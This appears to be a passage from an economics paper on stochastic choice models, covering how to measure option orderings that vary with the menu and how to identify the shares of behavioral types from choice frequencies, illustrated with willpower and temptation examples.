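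In *A Random Rule Model* (2026), people choose by simple rules, and observable features of the menu affect how common each rule is. Only rules that give a clear answer on a menu can account for choices from it. A progressive representation instead keeps the same types and weights for every menu, and only the ordering that compares the types may change.

### Measuring the ordering directly

Recent theory mostly leaves the choice of ordering to the analyst. Chambers and colleagues take the ordering as given, and Caradonna and Turansick's swap-progressive rule starts from a natural order of the options. Petri (2023) extended Filiz-Ozbay and Masatlioglu's uniqueness theorem to infinite collections of options, but the theorem still requires a given ordering. None of this work estimates how an ordering changes with the choice set, so an analyst who wants to use an ordering that varies this way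 may have to measure it.

She could ask people to rate how tempting each dish is, once with cake on the menu and once without. These ratings would be enough for the standard temptation models, where the ordering follows v. They would mislead her in the susceptibility example, where v stays the same but the order of the costs reverses. In that case, she would also need to know how hard each dish is to choose when something more tempting is available. People's choices between menus could help reveal this.

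In the earlier example, people's choices didn't show whether the pizzeria was the most memorable restaurant. A recall test, in which people name the local restaurants before and after the pizzeria opens, could provide the missing evidence. But naming restaurants on request is different from thinking of one at dinner time, and the test may remind people of places they would have forgotten. It would be safer to test one group and observe the choices of another.

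Response times are less useful for this purpose, because a delay alone doesn't show which option should rank higher.

Sometimes the analyst can see the order in which people come across the options. The list model of Cattaneo and colleagues keeps this order fixed and compares choices from different menus. They contrast it with a 2021 model by Ishii, Kovach and Ülkü, which keeps the menu fixed and changes the order of the list. If a shop rearranged its shelves whenever it added a product, the ordering would depend on the choice set and anyone could observe it.

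### Knowing the types instead

An analyst may know which types are possible without knowing how to order the options. Kops, Manzini and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Behavioral Types*, assume only that she knows which options each type might choose. For example, vegans never choose animal products. If she can match each type with a different option that it might choose, the choice frequencies on a single menu almost always determine the types' shares. If no such matching exists, the frequencies can't determine the shares.

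The three willpower types choose three different dishes from the full menu, so choices from that menu alone are enough to identify their shares. If the population may also include the diner with the squared temptation cost, they are no longer enough, because she takes the sandwich from the full menu, as someone with w = 2 does, and the two can't be distinguished.

A second menu can distinguish the diner from the customer with w = 2. When the only options are salad and cake, the diner takes salad and the customer takes cake. Among these four types, the share choosing salad over cake exceeds the share choosing salad from the full menu by exactly the diner's share of the population. In the willpower frequencies both shares are 50%, so there are no such diners. This calculation requires a complete list of the possible types, but no ordering of the dishes.
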